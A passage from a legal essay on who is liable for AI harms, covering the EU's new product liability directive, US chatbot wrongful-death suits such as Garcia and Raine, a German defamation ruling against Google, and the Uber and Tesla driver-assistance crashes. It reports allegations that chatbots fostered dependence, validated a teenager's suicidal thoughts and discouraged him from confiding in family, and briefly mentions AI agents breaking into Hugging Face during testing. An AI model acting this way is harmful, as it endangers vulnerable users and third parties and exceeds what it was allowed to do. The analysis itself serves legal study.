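Operators of less dangerous systems would have a duty to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. The experts also proposed that where a machine does the work of a human helper, its operator should be liable for it as for the helper. The machine would have to perform as well as a human until machines did better than humans, and then as well as comparable machines. This proposal deals with Boddington's worry that a bank could avoid liability by replacing a careless clerk with a program.

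Makers would be strictly liable for defects, including those that appeared after the sale if the maker still controlled updates. They would also have to build logging into some systems. If the logs were missing, the court would presume the facts the victim had needed them to prove.

Bertolini and Episcopo's *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* criticises the group for its "radical exclusion of electronic personhood" and for relying mainly on rules of evidence. It also argues that the group's distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty. Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2020 that the expert group's report was not the Commission's official position.

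The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020. It wrote in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) that AI systems did not need legal personality and that "their sole task is to serve humanity". It added that many of them were not so different from other technologies, some of which used even more complex software. Parliament had doubted three years earlier that autonomous robots were simple tools, but its new position was close to the claim that AI is merely a tool.

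Parliament called AI ordinary but did not conclude that ordinary law was enough. It foresaw that operators might raise the autonomy defence that California abolished five years later, and answered that whoever creates, maintains or controls a system should be accountable for the harm it causes. It asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and a presumption of fault for operators of other systems that caused harm.

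### An insulin app under two directives

The Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, one on defective products and one on fault-based liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Kiefer's *Software providers beware* explains that the 1985 rules did not make it clear enough when a maker was liable for software.

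Suppose a translator in Ghent has diabetes and uses a phone app that sets the dose of her insulin pump. The developer sells the app by subscription, updates it every month and lets it learn from her readings. One night it gives her far too much insulin. She collapses and breaks her wrist, which costs her €4,000 in treatment and €9,000 in lost earnings. The fall also breaks a €1,500 laptop she uses only for work.

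If the developer launched the app in 2025 and she downloaded it that year, the old rules would normally apply. The developer could argue that a downloaded subscription is not a product. Even if the court disagreed, she would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her collapse, and the 1985 directive gave her no right to see the developer's records. The developer could also argue that the defect did not exist when the app went on sale, because the app learned the dangerous behaviour afterwards. She could reply that an app able to learn such behaviour was defective from the start, an argument that is reasonable but risky to rely on.

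If the developer launches the app in 2027, the new directive treats it as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it in the cloud. The directive lists AI systems alongside operating systems and firmware, and treats their developers as manufacturers. Treating AI as ordinary software has often helped developers in American courts, but under the new European rules it makes them liable.

She first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps the pump's record of the dose and a doctor's report. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and update histories, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal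 use.

The app is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the court must consider its ability to keep learning. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that sort of defect typically causes that sort of injury. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She does not have to explain how the app works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, so the burden of proof has become lighter but remains with her.

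The developer also cannot argue in its defence that the app learned its behaviour after the sale, because that defence excludes software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer can have this kind of control without deciding, or even knowing, what dose the app will select on a particular night. This is much closer to the expert group's idea of controlling a risk than to the control claim that a tool does what its operator intends.

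The developer also cannot rely on its terms of use, because a contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and makers must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The directive therefore leaves little room for the claim that responsibility lies with the user. The court may still reduce the translator's award if she was at fault, for instance by failing to install an update that would have prevented the overdose.

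She should recover the €13,000, plus something for pain and suffering if Belgian law allows it. This directive does not cover the laptop because it was used exclusively for work.

The developer's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect while the developer controlled the app, even with the most advanced knowledge available. The expert group wanted to deny this defence to makers who control updates. The directive keeps the defence, though member states can remove it for particular kinds of product.

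Whether the defence works for a learning system will depend on how the court describes the defect, much as foreseeability does in negligence. Engineers know that a learning app can misread blood sugar and that a fixed limit on the dose would contain the damage, even though nobody could have known that the app would misread this woman's blood sugar on this night. The directive's preamble supports the broader description, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm. Matthias's elevator company would lose its excuse under that sentence, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and the defence is in the binding text.

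The launch date may matter less than it seems, because software keeps changing. If an update or the app's own learning substantially modifies it, the directive treats the modified app as reaching the market at that moment, so an app launched in 2025 could apparently come under the new rules.

Belgium must also write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, the deadline given in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if Belgium were late, the translator could not enforce the text directly against the developer. She would have to persuade a Belgian judge to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the Belgian state for her loss.

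### Who is left out

The translator has a strong claim mainly because the app physically injured her. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data. It does not impose liability for purely financial loss or discrimination, and companies cannot claim under it.

This excludes most of the victims described so far. The bank customer and Jake Moffatt lost only money. The cold store with the spoiled stock is a business. A job applicant rejected by biased software has suffered discrimination. All of them would need another legal basis for their claims.

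The omission of financial loss matters especially for AI agents, many of which are built to spend or move money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Chatbots raise a different problem, because the directive does not treat information as a product. If the translator injects the wrong dose because a chatbot told her to, the developer could argue that she relied on bad information, as if from an e-book, while she could argue that the program was defective. The directive does not clearly resolve this, and American judges are dealing with a similar question in lawsuits over chatbots.

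The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist who published the code, is liable for the software's defects.

Deployers mostly avoid product liability too, because a business that only uses someone else's AI system is not a manufacturer unless it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it and then puts it into service. The expert group intended its proposals for operators to cover this kind of business.

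### The directive the Commission withdrew

The second proposal of 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of this ground. It dealt with fault-based claims, which can be brought against deployers and, where national law permits, can cover financial loss. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023) describes the proposal's two main tools for claimants. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did.

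In the fraud program example, the bank had chosen a bad setting. The customer might prove that this was careless, but not that the setting, rather than something else in the program, caused the rejection. The proposal could have allowed a court to presume that it did. The presumption would not have helped her if the developer, the bank and the clerk had all taken reasonable care, so the proposal was much weaker than the strict liability that Parliament had wanted for high-risk systems.

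The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (European Parliament, 2025), a study for Parliament published that July, covers the history of European technology regulation since 2017 under the heading "a great reversal".

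The argument resumed in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer everyone would hold liable if it exploded in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had said much the same at a summit in Dublin (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

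Van Sparrentak's charger example is a good argument for the law Europe has already passed, since the new directive will treat a dangerous app much like a dangerous charger. The example fits the Hugging Face incident less well. The victim was a company, so the directive would give it no claim. The break-in also happened during testing, and the directive does not make a maker liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

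The AI Act does not fill this gap. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. These powers may prevent some accidents, but the fines go to the public budget, so they don't compensate anyone who is harmed. An injured person could sometimes use a breach of the Act's safety rules as evidence that a product was defective. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would still have to find a claim in national law, which usually means proving that somebody was careless.

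## Chatbots and deaths: is the product at fault, or the person using it?

Since 2024, American families have been suing chatbot makers over the deaths of relatives who had confided in the chatbots. The outcome depends partly on what kind of thing a chatbot is. In May 2026, in a case about a legal settlement, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told a federal judge in Illinois that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so it cannot practise law or encourage anyone to do anything (Mealey's, *OpenAI*, 2026). In San Francisco, where OpenAI faces dozens of suits over suicides and other harm, it argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

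The two positions are compatible, but the first doesn't support the second. In Illinois, OpenAI made the no-personhood claim, that software lacks the knowledge and intentions that some wrongs require. In San Francisco, it is arguing about which law applies to OpenAI itself. The word "tool" helps the families there, if anything, because most tools, such as ladders, are products.

### Products, services and expression

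The label affects whether the families can sue over a defect or must prove carelessness, and California law is unusually favorable to defect claims. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the same court let juries in defect cases hear about safety improvements made after the accident. A jury in a negligence case generally may not treat such improvements as proof of fault. The difference could matter to OpenAI, which announced parental controls and alerts after a family sued it in August 2025, as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

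American law has no settled definition of a product. The second Restatement of Torts, a summary of injury law, gives only examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The third defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. It also includes things like electricity if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Judges generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida collected the main cases. In one, a mother said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the judge held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive ideas. Another court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books.

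Courts treat a book's physical materials differently from the information in it. If the glue in a cookbook's binding poisons a reader, the publisher has sold a defective product, but most courts would not say so if one of the recipes poisons her.

Apps are harder to classify as products because the container and the contents are both software. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. The same year a federal judge in California let product liability claims proceed against social media companies over particular functions of their platforms. In 2022 a Florida court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who said the app's design had distracted the driver. The complaint did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

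Free speech is a separate defence. Even if a chatbot is a product, the First Amendment might stop a court from awarding damages for what the chatbot tells people. Both defences rely on the fact that a chatbot affects its user through words.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs an app where users talk to chatbots that play roles such as fictional people, celebrities and therapists. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to his mother Megan Garcia's lawsuit, he became addicted within a couple of months, mostly to characters based on the series *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged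 affectionate messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, that many of its characters insisted they were real people, and that the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds until August 2024. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. To rule on that request, she had to assume that these allegations were true, but no court has found that they are.

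The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. AEI, an American think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss such claims against media and technology companies, including claims over suicides. Conway accepted part of this. She held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but not that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a character in a video game, and Conway wrote that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that generates a chatbot's text.)

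Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about software that removes posts from social media. If a company writes an algorithm to delete posts supporting a particular view, the algorithm carries out the company's expressive choice. If the company asks an AI system to remove whatever is "hateful" and the system determines which posts qualify, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway thought the chatbot looked more like the second case "at this stage". She did not hold that its output could never be speech, although some later accounts say she did.

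This reasoning makes the control claim awkward for developers. A company has a better case for constitutional protection if it says its chatbot expresses what the company chose to express, but it then accepts authorship of the words that a child read. Saying that nobody chose the words avoids authorship but weakens the company's claim to be speaking. The obvious way out is to rely on users' right to hear the output, as Character Technologies did, but that still requires the output to be speech. Conway noted in passing that the chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights, so the no-personhood claim, which companies often find convenient, ruled out one possible source of protection.

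Garcia objected both to what the characters had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and to the app's design. She alleged that the app lacked age checks and a way to report problems, that users could not exclude indecent material, and that the company had programmed human mannerisms into the characters. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

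That reasoning is generous to plaintiffs, because the design of an app makes every conversation on it possible. The division is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a film or a game, where somebody wrote the dialogue. A developer trains a model to be warm and agreeable, but nobody writes the sentences it generates. If it keeps agreeing with a despairing teenager, his parents can accurately describe the fault as one of training or one of wording, and Conway gave no test for such a case.

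She also allowed the negligence claim. Florida law does not normally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital might. But it does impose a duty on those who create a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test. The European expert group's proposals put similar weight on control over a risk. Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

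Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American civil liberties group FIRE, describes Conway's treatment of the First Amendment as "cursory". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. No appeal court will review the order, because the parties settled before Conway reached the merits, according to Mondaq. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it, and the settlement didn't establish whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

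### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the case the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. The parents allege in their complaint that GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

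According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint says that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and that their conversations gradually became more personal. It calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. If that is true, OpenAI's systems held a record of the danger while he was still alive, though employees may not have read it.

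OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. In the filing quoted by TechSpot, it attributed the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". PC Gamer reported that OpenAI cited its terms, which required users to follow usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". The terms also included an instruction not to treat the output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". OpenAI added that Adam had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

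This is an unusually direct version of the user-responsibility claim. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming the AI but still allows this argument. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The terms of use are weaker evidence than OpenAI's filing suggests. A company that bans a use has foreseen it, so it can't easily call that use unforeseeable, and product law generally expects makers to guard against misuse they can foresee. The terms also may not bind a teenager, because minors can usually disown their contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf. OpenAI can still use the terms as evidence that Adam was partly at fault. California lets juries reduce damages for comparative fault even in strict liability cases, but a jury might well assign little or no fault to a 16-year-old in a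 mental health crisis.

OpenAI's argument about causation is more serious. Suicide usually has several causes, and a boy who was already at risk, and whose appeals to other people had failed, might have died without ever using a chatbot. But ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death. The family has to show that its design was a substantial cause, not the only one. The chat logs will help both sides, since they record what the system wrote but not what Adam would have done without it.

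The hundred referrals to crisis resources are also ambiguous. A safe system should refer people in crisis to help, and a jury could reasonably see the repetition as care. It could also conclude that the system had detected the danger a hundred times and continued the same conversation anyway. Much will depend on what the chatbot wrote between the referrals.

### The suits of 2026

In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to proceed together (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order lists suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps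 path forward*, 2026). Focal News counted 33 at the start of December.

One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that conversations with ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor to keep him engaged, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he began expressing suicidal thoughts. The families in the San Francisco cases say OpenAI's design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. No American court appears to have found yet that a chatbot caused a death.

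Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. Separate lawsuits blame ChatGPT for each death, with the suit over hers in state court and the suit over his in federal court. Daily Journal (2026) reported that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead. The ruling was procedural and did not address what ChatGPT had done.

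Adams's death differs from the others because somebody else was using the chatbot. The same is true of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Seven suits filed in April accuse OpenAI of negligence and of supplying the shooter with a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. Altman later apologised. Further suits allege that public relations officials overrode the OpenAI safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this.

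A person who shoots people is responsible for it, but the law can hold a second party responsible too. A claim that OpenAI's staff ignored a specific warning sign doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, a service or a tool. OpenAI has a stronger defense when it had no such warning. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it had no means of learning about the attack in advance and no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of a man killed there has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

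State governments have found a way to sue AI companies without having to show that a chatbot is a product. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can bring that charge just as easily against a company that sells a service as against one that sells a product. The charge concerns the company's own advertising and age ratings, so the state need not prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. However, a state's victory would not necessarily compensate the families.

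Social media litigation gives some idea of how juries may respond to chatbot cases. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 shielded them, and sent three cases to trial. The following March, verdicts in California and New Mexico held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Section 230 should be less useful to a chatbot company, because its own system, not another person, generates the text. For the same reason, the text is harder to separate from the design, and the First Amendment may matter more.

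### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the product question by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them bring product liability claims in federal court. The EU's new directive already counts software, but not information, as a product.

The bill would end OpenAI's argument that a chatbot is a service, but the company has other defences. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the harm. A statute also can't override the First Amendment, so if the Supreme Court decided that a chatbot's output is protected speech, the companies could raise that defence against the federal claims too. The bill would probably make the most difference to claims about design, such as missing age checks, where the speech defence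 is weakest and judges disagree about what counts as a product.

### Google's warning

The German ruling against Google in June 2026 involved no death, but it tested the argument that a warning moves responsibility to the user. Two publishers found that searches for their companies' names produced an AI summary falsely describing the companies as scams with a history of fraud. According to *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026), Google argued that a notice beneath the results told users that AI can make mistakes and that they should double-check. It also argued that the summary only conveyed what other people had written, like a list of search results.

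The court rejected both arguments. On the second, it found that the summary contained new information that came from no other author, so Google was responsible for it. Google plans to appeal.

Boyd, a philosopher, accuses technology companies of changing their account of what a chatbot is to suit each lawsuit. Google is a good example, since in Florida it had joined Character Technologies in arguing that a chatbot's output deserves protection as speech. A lawyer could defend both positions, because German defamation law and the American constitution involve different questions, but taking both makes it harder to believe that either is a considered view of what the technology is.

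The argument about the warning has a simpler flaw. Google warned searchers, but the false statement harmed the publishers, who could not make readers check it. If a reader believed the summary and took her business elsewhere, the publisher lost money because of her carelessness as well as Google's. A company can fairly use a warning to ask people to look after themselves, but the warning is a much weaker reason to leave a third party with the loss, whether that party is a publisher or the family of someone a chatbot user has killed.

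### When a warning is enough

When the user is also the victim, a warning is sometimes a fair way to divide the work of preventing harm. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to notices that leave verification to the user, but they accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI systems. A lawyer knows how to look up a case, can do it in minutes, and already owes that care to her client.

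Suppose a company sells one model in two apps. One app drafts letters for accountants, shows which ledger line each figure came from, and asks the accountant to check the figures before sending. The other is a companion app. It greets a lonely user every evening, remembers what she was worried about the day before, and tells her it missed her. The bottom of the screen has a disclaimer that it is not a real person and cannot give advice.

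The design of the accountants' app supports its warning, because the ledger lines make checking quick. If an accountant ignores both and sends a client the wrong figure, most of the fault is hers. The companion app's design undermines its warning, because the company is selling the feeling of a trustworthy friend. A user who fully accepted the warning would have little reason to keep using the app. She also has nothing like the ledger to check the app's reassurance against.

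Under the third Restatement of Torts, a maker who could reasonably have designed a danger out of a product can't simply warn people about it instead. To apply this rule, a court must decide what a reasonable alternative would have been, which is difficult for chatbots. Ending every conversation that mentions suicide could abandon the people who most need someone to talk to, and alerting the authorities would expose private conversations and sometimes be a mistake. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". That policy is sensible for a novelist writing about a suicide, but it doesn't justify treating a 14-year-old the same way. Checking ages is therefore among the easier alternatives to defend, even though adults would lose some privacy.

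Conway noted that under Florida law, someone who fails to read a product's warning cannot then claim that the lack of a better one caused the injury. But she let Garcia's claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. A notice inside a chat window would not have reached her. The person able to act on a warning is often a parent who never opens the app, especially when the user is a young child.

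A ladder maker never finds out who ignored its warning label, but a chatbot company that scans conversations for signs of danger may be able to tell that a user has seen the warning many times and is getting worse. At that point, repeating the warning is a weak substitute for changing how the system responds.

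## Driver assistance and driverless cars: when the driver stops being the operator

Carmakers also use warnings to keep responsibility with the user. They are in a stronger position than chatbot companies because a car that steers and brakes by itself usually still has somebody in the driver's seat. As long as the law treats that person as the driver, it can treat everything the car does as assistance to the driver.

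SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels according to what their makers designed them to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to take over at any moment |
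| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Up to Level 2, the legal premise is that the driver drives and the system assists. This combines two versions of the tool claim, that the driver controls the car and that the driver is therefore to blame for what it does. That is reasonable for ordinary cruise control, but at Level 2 the driver may do nothing for half an hour and then have two seconds to prevent a crash.

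Tesla's written warnings treated the driver as the operator of Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, describes warnings in the owner's manual and on the screen that told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to override the system. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was less consistent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Elish, 2019) quotes him saying in 2015 that the software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility".

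Aviation had adopted the same premise decades earlier. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when software flies it for most of the journey, and courts have upheld this. Elish objects that control has moved to the machines and their designers while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with a system it had designed to do all the driving on a mapped route. Because the system was unfinished, Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. Vasquez therefore had the job of a Level 2 driver, although Uber intended the car for the upper end of the SAE scale.

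The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that her steady walk would take her into the car's path. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators sometimes met such pedestrians.

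The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to alert the operator during that second. The car travelled about 60 feet in that time. By then even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The system therefore sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

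Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that an unmodified car might have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, nearly eleven minutes. She looked up about a second before impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. They named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

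They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber had also done too little about automation complacency, the well-documented tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the footage from the camera pointed at the remaining operator.

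An Arizona prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face charges, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who had limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

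Elish's best example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misunderstood what was happening and lost control. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew were prone to icing and had begun to replace. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's.

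The Tempe crash followed much the same pattern. Uber's system reported no faults during the trip because it was working as designed when it ignored Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed braking. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator.

Vasquez is still an awkward example of a moral crumple zone. The Air France pilots were trying to save the plane, whereas she was watching television and could have taken control of the car at once by touching the brake. Elish wrote before the investigators published their final report, which criticizes both Vasquez and Uber more severely than the preliminary one did. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one criminally punished for an accident to which Uber had contributed a great deal.

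Elish says she was writing about public perceptions of blame, but criminal law can easily produce the same result. A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty and does not divide fault into percentages. It is much easier to prove that one operator watched her phone than that any particular manager was reckless about staffing.

Elish also questions whether Uber should have created the role at all, since people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly from a machine. According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme because it did not think it could solve this problem.

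### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can divide fault, as one in Miami did in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

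According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it gave McGee no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was traveling at 62 miles per hour and was about 150 feet from the point of impact. It displayed a visual alert, but McGee was not looking at the screen.

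Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology", in a statement quoted by WYSU (2025). It blamed a distracted driver who was speeding, with a foot on the accelerator, "overriding the car's system". A driver who presses the accelerator has taken over at least part of the job. But both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal by 20 per cent, so McGee and the software were, in a sense, both controlling the car. A later crash in Texas, in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman, was more clear-cut. The safety board found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

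Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims that Tesla had built the car badly or negligently misrepresented it, Fortune (2025) reported. She let the jury consider claims about the system's design and Tesla's warnings. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, identifies two complaints about the design: that drivers could switch Autopilot on in unsafe conditions, and that it did not monitor their attention well enough.

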